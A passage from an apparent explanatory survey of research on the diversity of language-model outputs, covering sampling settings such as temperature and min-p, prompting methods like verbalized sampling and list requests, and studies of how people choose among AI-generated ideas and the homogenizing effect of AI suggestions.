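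Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested whether one model could imitate a varied group of people. They collected metaphors from native and non-native speakers of English, then gave models descriptions of the same people, including age, education and first language, and asked for metaphors in their place. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group. The most varied, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 75.3 percent of the diversity of the people who wrote without AI. This measure also uses embeddings. Each simulated group came from a single model, so the result does not show how varied the metaphors from a mix of models would be.

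*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such comparisons may exaggerate the human advantage, because embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, and models phrase their ideas more uniformly than people do. The paper therefore used a measure based on meaning and gave people and models matching instructions. In two studies of product ideas, models produced more varied ideas than people did under a combination of prompting methods. This shows that the human advantage depends on the instructions, but it does not contradict the finding that models converge when given an ordinary prompt.

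The framework also suggests why groups of people are varied. Each person knows different things and so starts from a different stock of ideas, whereas repeated calls to a model all draw on the same stock. Several models could provide different stocks only to the extent that their training gave them different knowledge and habits.

### Whether to ask several models

In Davey and colleagues' figures, switching from one model to different models lowers the average similarity from 0.857 to 0.750, which closes slightly more than half the gap between one model and different people. The reanalysis's pooled figures for metaphors also imply a drop in average similarity, from 0.805 within one model to about 0.65 between different models. Someone who has been asking a single model therefore has good reason to expect some more variety from others.

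The additional variety may be mostly in wording, since neither comparison separates ideas from style. Different wording would still help an owner choosing the exact words for the window, but the river example shows that even dozens of models can add very few new kinds.

Using a different company's model does not guarantee a different answer either, and on some tasks it is a poor way to get different kinds of ideas. Wenger and Kenett compared five models from Meta's Llama family with the seven models from different makers. The average distance was 0.441 within the family and 0.445 between makers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from various providers kept proposing digital and technological solutions, even when its prompts made individual ideas more unusual.

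A model can also add variety by being worse at the task. Davey and colleagues found that the better a model could translate into a language, the less varied its answers in that language were compared with human answers. Some of the smallest models scored as very diverse because their text was incoherent. Adding such a model to a pool would lower the average similarity without adding a usable option.

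The owner can test whether a second model adds variety by asking each model for ten slogans in separate conversations and sorting all twenty by selling point. The first model might have produced the second's new selling points with more attempts, so a fair comparison also needs ten more slogans from the first. If these bring as many new selling points as the second model's ten, the second model has added no more variety than extra draws from the first.

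## How sampling settings and prompts change the option set

The owner can vary a single model's answers by changing the sampling settings or the prompt. Sampling settings affect how each token is chosen and mostly vary the wording. A prompt can make one answer depend on another, for instance by asking for a slogan unlike the earlier ones, and this increases the number of distinct kinds of answer more than changing the settings does.

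### Temperature, top-p and min-p

Suppose the model is about to write the first word of a slogan. It gives "Fast" a probability of 50 percent, "Quick" 25 percent, "Ready" 13 percent and "Save" 10 percent. It spreads the other 2 percent evenly over 20,000 words that make no sense here, so each has a probability of one in a million. The first three words lead to slogans about quick repairs, and "Save" leads to slogans about money.

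Temperature, T, changes each probability p as follows:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them before rescaling, which favours the leading word and cuts "Save" to 3 percent. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which favours unlikely words. A senseless word with a probability of one in a million then gets a weight of one in a thousand, so 20,000 such words add up to 20, while the four sensible words add up to only 1.9. After rescaling, the program draws a senseless word 91 percent of the time.

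Cut-offs deal with this problem by discarding unlikely tokens. *Top-p* keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least p. *Min-p* discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's probability. *Turning Up the Heat* (Baker, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presented min-p to researchers after Baker had shared the idea with hobbyists who run open models.

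| Setting | Quick-repair words | "Save" | Senseless words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Temperature 1 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 or min-p 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Temperature 2 | 7% | 1% | 91% |
| Temperature 2, then top-p 0.9 | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| Temperature 2, then min-p 0.1 | 83% | 17% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the two cut-offs have the same effect. At a temperature of 2, top-p lets through about 17,800 of the senseless words, because together they now have most of the probability. Min-p removes them all, because each has far less than a tenth of the probability of "Fast". If the program applies top-p before the temperature, it removes the senseless words before their probability rises, and the result is the same as in the last row.

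### Why varied words need not bring varied ideas

Even the settings in the last row add little variety of ideas. Compared with a temperature of 1 and the same cut-off, they raise the Shannon effective number of first words from 3.30 to 3.80, but the effective number of selling points only from 1.39 to 1.57. Much of the extra randomness affects the choice among "Fast", "Quick" and "Ready", which all lead to the same promise. Ten independent slogans would include at least one about money 84 percent of the time instead of 66 percent, and no third selling point would appear.

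In a real slogan, the model can return to its most likely idea even after an unusual first word. For example, "Save" can continue as "Save your morning, we'll fix it by noon". Once the opening has committed the slogan to a promise, most later draws affect only its wording.

Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that answers to open-ended requests stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures. They attribute part of this similarity to the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's in a chat. Temperature doesn't affect these markers because the program inserts them instead of sampling them from the model.

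A newer sampler sometimes excludes the most probable tokens. *XTC* (2026) compares it with ordinary sampling on 24 pairs of texts from Google's Gemma 3, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o as judges. Both judges rated the sampler's texts as less repetitive, and neither found a significant change in overall quality, though 24 pairs are too few to rule out a modest loss. The judges rated each text separately, so their scores cannot show whether a set of ten texts from the sampler would contain more ideas.

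### The dispute over min-p

Jiang and colleagues tested min-p sampling in their Artificial Hivemind study, with a cut-off of 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Fewer pairs of answers from the same model had a cosine similarity above 0.9, but 61.2 percent still exceeded 0.8, compared with only 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas. They originally concluded that preserving variety requires changes in training, but in their revised paper they treat training and sampling methods as two parts of a solution.

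Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), who reanalysed the study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, object that the failure of one sampler, min-p, is not evidence about other remedies, such as prompts. They add that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity in the first place, relying on *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), an earlier critique by Schaeffer and Kazdan, both from the same team, and Denisov-Blanch.

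The critique re-examined scores that Baker and colleagues had collected from people who rated texts for quality and diversity. The original analysis compared min-p with top-p and left out the scores for sampling with temperature alone, a third of the data. The critics compared min-p with both alternatives on quality and diversity at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 12 comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests. Without such a correction, 12 independent tests of a sampler with no real advantage would produce at least one false positive 46 percent of the time.

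Only one result survived, which was that min-p gave better quality than temperature alone at a temperature of 3. This fits the example of the slogan's first word, where min-p mainly keeps out nonsense. None of the six diversity comparisons survived.

Baker and colleagues responded with a second study, which used complete stories, different settings and a new scoring guide. According to the critique, min-p led only under conditions where its own quality and diversity were lower than under other conditions. The critics also tested nine models, in base and post-trained versions, on GSM8K school mathematics problems. Min-p had no consistent advantage when every sampler had the same number of settings to try. That test measures accuracy, so it bears on Baker and colleagues' claims about quality but not those about diversity.

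Min-p may still have a small effect on diversity, since the first study had only 53 participants and could have missed one. But these results undermine any argument that new training is needed because min-p failed. Jiang and colleagues' test is still evidence against relying on sampling settings in general to increase diversity, because it also doubled the temperature and most pairs of answers remained very similar.

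### Asking separately and asking again

In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of getting eight answers from a model:

- *Independent resampling* sends the same prompt eight times in separate conversations.
- *Paraphrasing* also uses separate conversations, but words the prompt differently in each.
- A *system prompt*, which is a standing instruction placed before the request, tells the model that it strives to give every user a novel answer.
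- *Asking again* keeps one conversation going. After each answer, the user requests a different one, and the model can see everything it has already written.

They tried all four on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, with the 100 hand-written prompts. Paraphrasing and the system prompt were only slightly better than resampling. Asking again brought all three models roughly level with the eight people who answered the same prompts. It also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro higher utility scores than the people, so the extra answers were not simply bad ones.

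The models could therefore produce many more kinds of answer than they did by default. Under the first three methods, the model writes each answer without seeing the others, so the most common kind can come up every time. The model that writes about quick repairs 80 percent of the time, and about three other subjects the rest of the time, produces an average of 1.71 kinds in four separate requests. If it reliably avoided the subjects it had already used, four requests in one conversation would produce all four kinds.

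A model may treat a request for "another slogan" as a request for another wording, so an owner who wants a new selling point should probably ask for one. Asking again is also slower, because each request has to wait for the previous answer and the model has to process a longer conversation each time.

### Rewording the request

The weak result for the novelty instruction seems to conflict with *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), in which Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch reported that the choice of prompt could make GPT-4's ideas for new student products considerably more varied, as measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment that helps explain the conflict, because it measured both embeddings and ideas.

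They started from the prompt "Write a metaphor about" followed by one of 12 topics, such as time, love or food, and chose five alternatives before seeing any results:

- The first alternative added the word "creative".
- Another asked for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés.
- A third asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain and promised bonus points for creativity.
- The poet persona told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.
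- The last told the model to consider what most language models would write and then take a different approach.

Fifteen models answered each version 50 times per topic, for a total of 54,000 answers including those to the plain prompt. The researchers measured the embeddings' spread in three ways, using Rao's quadratic entropy and two measures of how many directions the answers vary in. They calculated each measure at three levels: within single models, between the models' average answers, and for all answers pooled. Across all topics, measures and levels, each alternative produced more spread than the plain prompt in 80 to 92 percent of comparisons.

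The poet persona had the largest effect on the pooled answers. Its metaphors were about 26 percent shorter than those from the plain prompt, so longer answers cannot explain the effect. By Rao's measure, however, different models' average answers were no further apart with the persona than without it.

To count ideas, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 read samples of 100 answers per topic and assign each answer one main idea. They did this for the plain prompt, the poet persona and the instruction to avoid the usual answer.

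| Measure, with the 15 models pooled | Plain prompt | Poet persona |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Effective number of ideas (order 1) | 3.34 | 3.99 |
| Share of answers with the most common idea | 39% | 18% |

The effective number of ideas rose by about a fifth with the poet persona, and to 3.97 with the instruction to avoid the usual answer. Neither change was statistically significant; the smallest p-value in any test of the number of ideas was 0.39.

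#### Why effective rank and the number of ideas disagree

*Effective rank* starts from the average of all the embeddings and looks at how the answers depart from it. It splits the total variation among perpendicular directions, and v is each direction's share:

effective rank = 2^(sum of v × log2(1/v))

This measure applies the Vendi Score formula after subtracting the average, which removes whatever all the answers have in common. It uses each direction's share of the variation, so the result depends only on how many directions the answers vary in and how evenly, not on the size of the differences.

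As a result, effective rank does not distinguish small differences from large ones. Ten paraphrases with a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.95 have an effective rank of 9, and so do ten different ideas with a pairwise similarity of 0.7. The metaphors about time show the same problem in real data. Within single models, time had the second-highest effective rank of the 12 topics, although it was the least varied by average similarity. Most answers compared time to a river, but their small differences in wording pointed in many directions.

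Rao's quadratic entropy does respond to the size of the differences. Its effective number rises only from 1.52 to 1.80 for the same embeddings. Raw cosine similarities make both numbers too low, but the 18 percent increase is far closer to the change in the number of ideas than to the near-tripling of the effective rank.

For someone choosing an idea, the number of ideas is the relevant measure. If effective rank is treated as the number of options, the poet persona appears to add 1.46 bits to what a pick can contribute. Based on the labelled ideas, the estimate is 0.26 bits, with no firm evidence that the true figure is above zero. Someone choosing the exact wording of a metaphor may gain more from the persona, but effective rank does not count distinct wordings either.

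The idea count could also miss rarer ideas, because it included only those that appeared in at least ten of the 100 answers. Under the two alternative prompts, the share of answers outside the counted ideas rose from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. A person who drew ten answers from the pool would therefore get about four of these instead of two. That would add about two kinds of idea to choose from if each answer expressed a new one, but nothing useful if the answers were muddled or merely odd. The researchers could not tell which was the case, and they did not measure the quality of the answers.

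### Asking for a list

The owner can also ask for all ten slogans at once. The model then has the earlier slogans in its context as it writes each new one, as it does when someone asks again, but the owner sends only one request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that asked for one answer, two answers or as many as possible in each reply. Asking for as many as possible gave the most diverse set.

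Their main experiment used 18 open-weight models and sets of 50 answers. On held-out prompts from real users, a model picked at random for each prompt gave 27.8 different kinds of answer on average, according to the NoveltyBench classifier. Choosing among them could therefore carry up to about 4.8 bits, compared with 5.6 if all 50 answers were different. The long lists contained many repeats, but far more kinds of answer than ten separate answers could.

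#### Verbalized sampling

In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. The owner might ask for five slogans this way, and could add that every probability should be below 10 percent, which steers the model towards unusual answers. The model writes these probabilities as part of its text, so they may not match how likely it actually is to produce each slogan.

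*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training concentrates a model on the most typical reply to each request, partly through typicality bias, and so recommends requests whose typical reply is varied. A request for a joke typically gets the model's favourite joke, and a request for five jokes typically gets five related ones. A request for several jokes with their probabilities should get something closer to the range of jokes in the model's original training text.

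One of their tests supports this reasoning. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet ten times for American states with probabilities and averaged the results. The averages were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked directly for a single state, models mostly answered California or Texas.

The creative writing tests used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. Every method produced 30 answers per prompt, with verbalized sampling doing so in six batches of five. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Diversity, measured as 1 minus the average cosine similarity, was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high with verbalized sampling as with single requests.

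That comparison combines the effects of asking for a list and asking for probabilities. The team's human ratings separate them. For each type of writing, 30 people rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Type of writing | Single requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

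For jokes, the plain list accounts for 93 percent of the gain, but the probabilities account for most of the gain for poems and nearly all of it for stories. Slogans are short like jokes, so an owner who wants slogans may do almost as well with a plain list, although nobody in this study rated them.

Verbalized sampling also worked on models that had lost much of their variety in post-training. For Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, the diversity of single poems fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 10.8 percent after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it was about 30 percent.

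Asking for more answers in one reply can reduce quality. Both plain lists and basic verbalized sampling lowered quality scores, though less for larger models than for smaller ones. Very long lists also made the answers worse, so the team asked for only five at a time. Two elaborated versions improved quality in the larger models. One asked for written reasoning first, and the other requested further batches in the same conversation.

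#### Independent tests of verbalized sampling

Other teams have confirmed part of these results. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested verbalized sampling on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Diversity was about 1.4 times that of ordinary sampling on one set of story prompts and 1.7 to 1.9 times on the other. Quality rose for both models on both sets, by 1 to 7 points out of 100, which is better than the original findings for smaller models would suggest. Xu and colleagues were comparing the method with their own, so they had no reason to favour it.

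This test did not include a plain list, so it cannot show that the probabilities helped. The test and Liu and colleagues' comparison of prompts together support asking for several answers at once. The evidence for adding probabilities comes mainly from the inventors' own tests, where the benefit over a plain list varied with the type of writing.

Verbalized sampling can also be combined with changes to the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that restores some layers of a post-trained model to their state before post-training. When every model received the same verbalized sampling prompt, the restored models still gave the most diverse answers in all three model families tested.

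### Using a random string

Lists and repeated requests work because the model can take its other answers into account. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) instead gets variety from separate requests by telling the model to write a random string first and then use that string to decide on its answer.

To write a slogan, the model might list four selling points, numbered 0 to 3, and write the string "k7Qz". The standard character codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing that by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so the model writes about selling point 1, the second on the list. The string randomizes the choice of idea, whereas temperature mostly varies the words. If all four selling points became equally likely, ten separate slogans would cover 3.77 different selling points on average instead of 2.45.

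The model's string does not have to be perfectly random, because Misaki and Akiba prove that the remainder gets closer to uniform as the string grows if the characters are independent and none of their distributions is too lopsided. In tests of choosing among given options with stated probabilities, the method reduced DeepSeek-R1's distance from the target distribution by 87 to 98 percent.

Misaki and Akiba found that, for open-ended prompts, DeepSeek-R1 usually listed candidates and used the string to pick one. For creative prompts, it more often wrote a template and filled in the details using different parts of the string. Changing such details, for instance a character's name, may not produce a new kind of option.

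The method depends on the model's ability to do the arithmetic, and Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often fail. A model can also use only the first character of its string, and then any bias in that character carries over to its answers. Misaki and Akiba tested open-ended prompts only on DeepSeek-R1, so their results do not show how much other models would gain.

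#### Training a model to use random noise

Xu and colleagues' own method, PRISM, published in October 2026, builds a similar source of randomness into the model. It has two parts:

1. For each training prompt, a program collects answers from several teacher models and selects a few that together cover as many different features as possible. For stories, these features are clusters of similar texts.
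2. During training and later use, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of a few special tokens in the prompt. Because the same prompt appears with different answers and different noise, the model can learn to treat the noise as a signal for which answer to write.

The team trained the two small Qwen and Llama models on 10,000 story prompts and collected 30 stories for each test prompt. On the WritingPrompts benchmark, training raised the Qwen model's diversity from 30.2 to 41.4, almost the same as with verbalized sampling (42.1). Its quality score rose from 36.1 to 51.0, compared with 42.3 with verbalized sampling. PRISM also had the highest quality among the small-model methods in the other three combinations of model and benchmark.

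Most of the added diversity came from the training examples. A Qwen model trained on the selected stories without noise reached 40.1 on the same benchmark, so the noise added only 1.3 points of diversity. This agrees with the finding that narrow examples narrow a model's output. The noise raised quality more than diversity, from a score of 41.8 without it. PRISM requires access to the model's weights, so it is of little use to an owner with a commercial chatbot.

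### The number of kinds in a fixed set

Misaki and Akiba compare the methods most directly, using the NoveltyBench classifier to count kinds of answer. DeepSeek-R1 gave eight separate answers to each hand-written prompt. The first row is the baseline, and each of the other four rows changes one thing.

| Method | Kinds in eight answers | Ceiling in bits | Utility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a diverse answer, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 2.23 | 5.17 |
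| Temperature 0.8 | 5.03 | 2.33 | 5.52 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 2.48 | 6.03 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 2.49 | 5.57 |
| String Seed of Thought | 6.19 | 2.63 | 5.92 |

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 added 0.87 kinds, more than half of the 1.49 that String Seed of Thought added. Gwern's claim that temperature is "useless" is therefore too strong, at least for a model that starts from a low setting. Temperature 1.0 also had the highest utility, so String Seed of Thought produced more kinds than temperature 1.0 did, but not a better set overall.

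On NoveltyBench's prompts from real users, the random string raised the count from 3.39 to 5.25 kinds (1.76 to 2.39 bits). Misaki and Akiba did not try higher temperatures there, so a higher temperature alone might have produced part of this gain. Paraphrasing helped DeepSeek-R1 more than it helped the three models in NoveltyBench's own comparison, which suggests that its effect varies by model.

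For someone who wants ten slogans, the simplest way to get more kinds is to ask for all ten in one list. Asking again in the same conversation works on the same principle. Min-p has no demonstrated effect on the number of kinds, and instructions to be original have a small or uncertain effect. The tests of PRISM and most tests of verbalized sampling measured how similar embeddings or pairs of texts were, so the gains they found can't be converted into a number of kinds.

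### When added variety is noise

A diversity score can rise while the options get worse. In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues added random noise to a Llama model that had not learned to use it. The diversity of its WritingPrompts stories rose from 29.6 to 36.3, but their quality fell from 41.7 to 35.2, because the noise disturbed the writing instead of varying which good story the model wrote.

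Scores that combine diversity and quality can also mislead. Liu and colleagues add up the quality of all the different answers in a set. On real users' prompts, the single model with the highest total was a version of OLMo 2 with only 1 billion parameters. It gave 42.6 different answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0 out of 10, while a model picked at random gave 27.8 with an average of 3.7. Many mediocre answers can add up to a high total, but this doesn't help the owner, who will use only one slogan.

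The normal model of value gives a rough estimate of how much average quality is worth giving up for independent options. In that model, choosing the best of ten slogans gained 0.49 standard deviations when their values had a correlation of 0.9, and 1.54 when they were independent. Replacing ten near-duplicates with ten independent slogans is therefore worthwhile if average quality falls by less than about 1.05 standard deviations. If the owner's estimates have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true values, that limit falls to about 0.53.

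## How people choose from sets of AI proposals

The owner can easily read ten slogans, but when a model writes thousands of proposals, a program usually does part of the choosing by removing repeats and ranking the rest before a person sees any.

### From 4,000 research ideas to 11

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, describe such a process in detail. They wanted to know whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could propose research projects as good as those of experts. All the projects were new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as coding and factuality. The process had four steps for each topic:

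1. The model wrote 4,000 short ideas. The prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them.
2. A program compared the ideas' MiniLM embeddings and dropped every idea whose cosine similarity with an earlier one was above 0.8. About 200 ideas remained.
3. The model expanded these into full proposals, and automatic checks for novelty and feasibility removed about 1 percent.
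4. The model judged the proposals in pairs over five rounds, always pairing proposals with similar records, and the winner of each pair earned a point.

The top proposals then went to human reviewers. Their number varied by topic, from 4 for mathematics to 11 for factuality.

| Factuality ideas | Number left | Ceiling on one pick, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| As generated | 4,000 | 11.97 |
| After removing repeats | about 200 | 7.64 |
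| After the automatic checks | about 198 | 7.63 |
| After ranking | 11 | 3.46 |

Removing repeats lowered the ceiling by 4.32 bits, but most of those bits represented choices between versions of the same idea. Ranking lowered it by another 4.17 bits by discarding ideas the program had counted as different. Someone who picked one of the 11 finalists would therefore have made less than half of the selection among distinct ideas. For mathematics, with four finalists, the person's share would be 2 of 7.64 bits.

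Generating more ideas would not have helped much, because the number of distinct ideas levelled off as the model produced more. Showing a model its earlier answers works well for eight answers, but it did not prevent repetition across 4,000.

The figure of 200 is rough. Two of the ideas, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting", have a similarity of 0.77, so they count as different under the rule. Two ideas about breaking questions down like fractals have a similarity of 0.81, so they count as repeats. Most readers would probably call both pairs near-duplicates.

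The rule can also discard different ideas, because it compares each idea with every earlier one, including those it has already dropped. In the four slogans that led step by step from a quick repair to a free lunch, each resembles the one before it, so the rule would keep only "Back on the road by noon" and drop the free-lunch idea entirely. If it compared each slogan only with those it had kept, it would also keep one free-lunch slogan. Either way, it keeps the earliest version of an idea, even if a later one is better.

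### What a person's choice added

The study's first author also picked 49 proposals by hand, with the same number per topic as the model's selection. Reading every proposal in full would have meant reading about 1.6 million words. Seventy-nine experts then scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

| Average score | Experts' ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, picked by a person |
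|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The person's picks scored higher than the model's on every measure, with the largest difference, 0.49 points, in the overall score. This figure understates the effect of the person's choice because the two sets share 17 or 18 ideas (the paper gives both figures). The review counts imply that 39 of the 109 reviews in each set are of shared ideas, so the ideas that only the person picked scored about 0.76 points higher than those that only the model picked. Si and colleagues tested each AI set against the experts' ideas but not against the other AI set. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference this large only a few percent of the time, but the result reflects only one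 person's judgement.

The model distinguished the quarter of ideas that reviewers rated highest from the quarter they rated lowest with 53.3 percent accuracy, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The reviewers did not agree much among themselves either, scoring 56.1 percent on a similar test. The same model had scored 71.4 percent at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones, but that success did not carry over to ranking these ideas.

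If the ranking was close to random, it lowered the expected value of the chosen idea. In the normal model of value, a perfect judge gains 2.75 standard deviations by choosing among 200 independent ideas, but only 1.59 if limited to 11 of them taken at random.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Reviewers of a proposal can only guess how the project would turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study, with 24 getting an AI idea and 19 an expert's. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running experiments and writing a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the source of the idea.

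The AI ideas fell from an average overall score of 5.38 before the work to 3.41 after it, while the experts' ideas fell from 4.60 to 3.97. The AI ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness also fell significantly more. After the work, the experts' ideas scored higher on all four measures, but the differences were not statistically significant when each idea was counted once.

Among the 24 AI ideas, the correlation between early and later scores was −0.09 for the overall score and −0.32 for excitement. With so few ideas, even −0.32 could easily be chance, so this does not show that exciting ideas turn out worse. But it gives no sign that picking the highest-rated idea would have led to a better project. The early scores might have worked better on the full 200 ideas, since the selection of these 24 had probably already removed some of the weakest.

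The first study suggests one reason. Reviewers' overall scores for the proposals correlated at 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility. Reviewers of the finished projects paid much more attention than the proposal reviewers to weak comparisons, high costs and disappointing results. So a pick can carry several bits of information about which project someone does but almost none about how well it goes, as with the programmer's two untested patches.

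### Filters that remove repeats and filters that rank

The owner's list of twenty slogans shows how the two kinds of filter differ. Sixteen slogans are about quick repairs, two are about saving money, one is about the mechanics, and one is about the neighbourhood. Suppose a program shortens the list using quality scores that are unrelated to the selling point.

| What the owner sees | Selling points, on average | Ceiling on the choice of selling point, in bits |
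|---|---|---|
| All twenty slogans | 4 | 2 |
| One slogan per selling point | 4 | 2 |
| The four highest-scoring slogans | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| One slogan per selling point, then the two highest-scoring | 2 | 1 |

Removing repeats keeps every selling point available to the owner and makes the list much easier to read. But the program still chooses the wording, so an owner who wanted the best of the sixteen quick-repair slogans loses up to 4 bits of choice. Whoever defines a repeat for the filter also decides which differences matter, and the owner may disagree.

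Ranking without removing repeats can make the list narrower than the original. In 38 percent of cases, the four highest-scoring slogans all promise a quick repair, because most of the twenty do. If familiar ideas also score higher, the business partner who wants a slogan about the neighbourhood will hardly ever see one. It is better to rank only within each selling point and show the best slogan for each, which keeps the full 2 bits and improves the examples.

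Some programs also make the final choice. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared the choices people made for themselves from 150 options with the choices AI agents made for them. The agents' choices were less distinctive and less diverse, but people's own choices were also less diverse than random picks, so some of the narrowing comes from ordinary human taste.

### Writers who could ask for more ideas

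Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the clearest experiment on the number of suggestions, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. Some had no AI, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

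| Change compared with no AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the same group (points out of 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Letting writers get five ideas instead of one made their stories significantly more useful, meaning better suited to the audience and more likely to become a publishable book. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a test of creativity. The most creative writers gained little, although they asked for ideas just as often.

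Writers who could request up to five ideas from GPT-4 requested 2.55 on average, and only 24.5 percent requested all five. A choice among 2.55 options corresponds to 1.35 bits, compared with 2.32 for five. The ideas probably also repeated one another, because every request on a topic used the same prompt, which did not include the earlier ideas.

Extra ideas may have helped writers in ways other than giving them more to choose from. Writers could combine several ideas, or read them and think of something else. The stories in both AI groups were about 5 percent more similar to an AI idea than the stories written without AI were. But when a writer had requested several ideas, Doshi and Hauser compared the story only with the first. A story based on the third idea would also resemble the first if the two were near-duplicates, so one cannot tell from this comparison which idea the writer used.

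Other writing studies confirm that people differ in how often they ask for suggestions. In *Ai.llude* (2024), some writers asked sparingly, while others asked in bursts and deleted suggestions until one was useful, in effect choosing by a fixed standard. Some writers kept a suggestion's idea but rewrote the wording, and others kept the wording but dropped the idea. In such cases, log2 k measures only part of what the person contributed.

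### Similarity across people

AI suggestions can improve each person's result while making different people's results more alike. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers offered either one or five AI ideas wrote stories that were more similar to one another than those of writers without AI. Offering five ideas instead of one helped individual writers without clearly making the group's stories more varied. The increase in similarity was slightly smaller with five ideas, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

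In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) compared people who brainstormed with ChatGPT to people who brainstormed with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards for prompting creative thought. Each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT.

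de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity across users. It was stronger when the task limited what people could write about. Publication bias did not explain it.

More varied AI suggestions might keep people's ideas from becoming more similar. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people wrote essays alone, with one model, or with two different models that had complementary roles. The average similarity between people's ideas was 0.735 without AI and 0.748 with one model. With two models it was close to the level without AI, but the difference from one model was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Because the models' roles changed along with their number, the experiment cannot separate any effect of one from the other.

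How similar people's picks are also depends on their tastes. If two shops each take a single slogan from the model that writes about quick repairs 80 percent of the time, there is a 65.5 percent chance that the slogans make the same selling point. If everyone instead picks from ten independent slogans, the chance of a match falls to 38 percent when half share the owner's tastes and half the partner's, but rises to almost 100 percent when everyone shares the owner's tastes.

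### Which option people take

Fewer studies record which proposal people pick. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people sets of eight posters in a grid and asked which they liked most. The researchers had arranged the posters on a scale from minimal to busy. When a set covered the whole scale, people picked one of the two central posters 56 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random picks. When all eight posters were similar, they picked one of the central two 34 percent of the time.

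Chen and Jiao conclude that more variety pushes people towards the middle, but in the similar sets they counted picks of only two of the four central posters. If people picked the other two just as often, central posters got 68 percent of the picks in the similar sets, a higher share than in the varied ones.

The result for the varied sets does not depend on that comparison. People may prefer the centre because they avoid extremes or because moderately busy posters look better. The posters were handmade because the researchers could not control the variety of AI images closely enough. A preference for the centre reduces the entropy of the picks only slightly. If 56 percent of picks go to two of eight posters, the entropy can still be up to 2.69 bits, compared with 3 bits when all eight are equally popular.

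People may be less likely to choose unusual options when they are looking for quality. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students, 29 of them drone hobbyists, to pick the best of several AI-generated drones for tasks such as monitoring wildfires. The students favoured designs that performed well as long as they also looked conventional and symmetrical. They chose most accurately when they saw only performance figures, and adding a picture of the drone could make them less accurate by drawing their attention away from the differences that mattered for the task.

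### Long lists and limited attention

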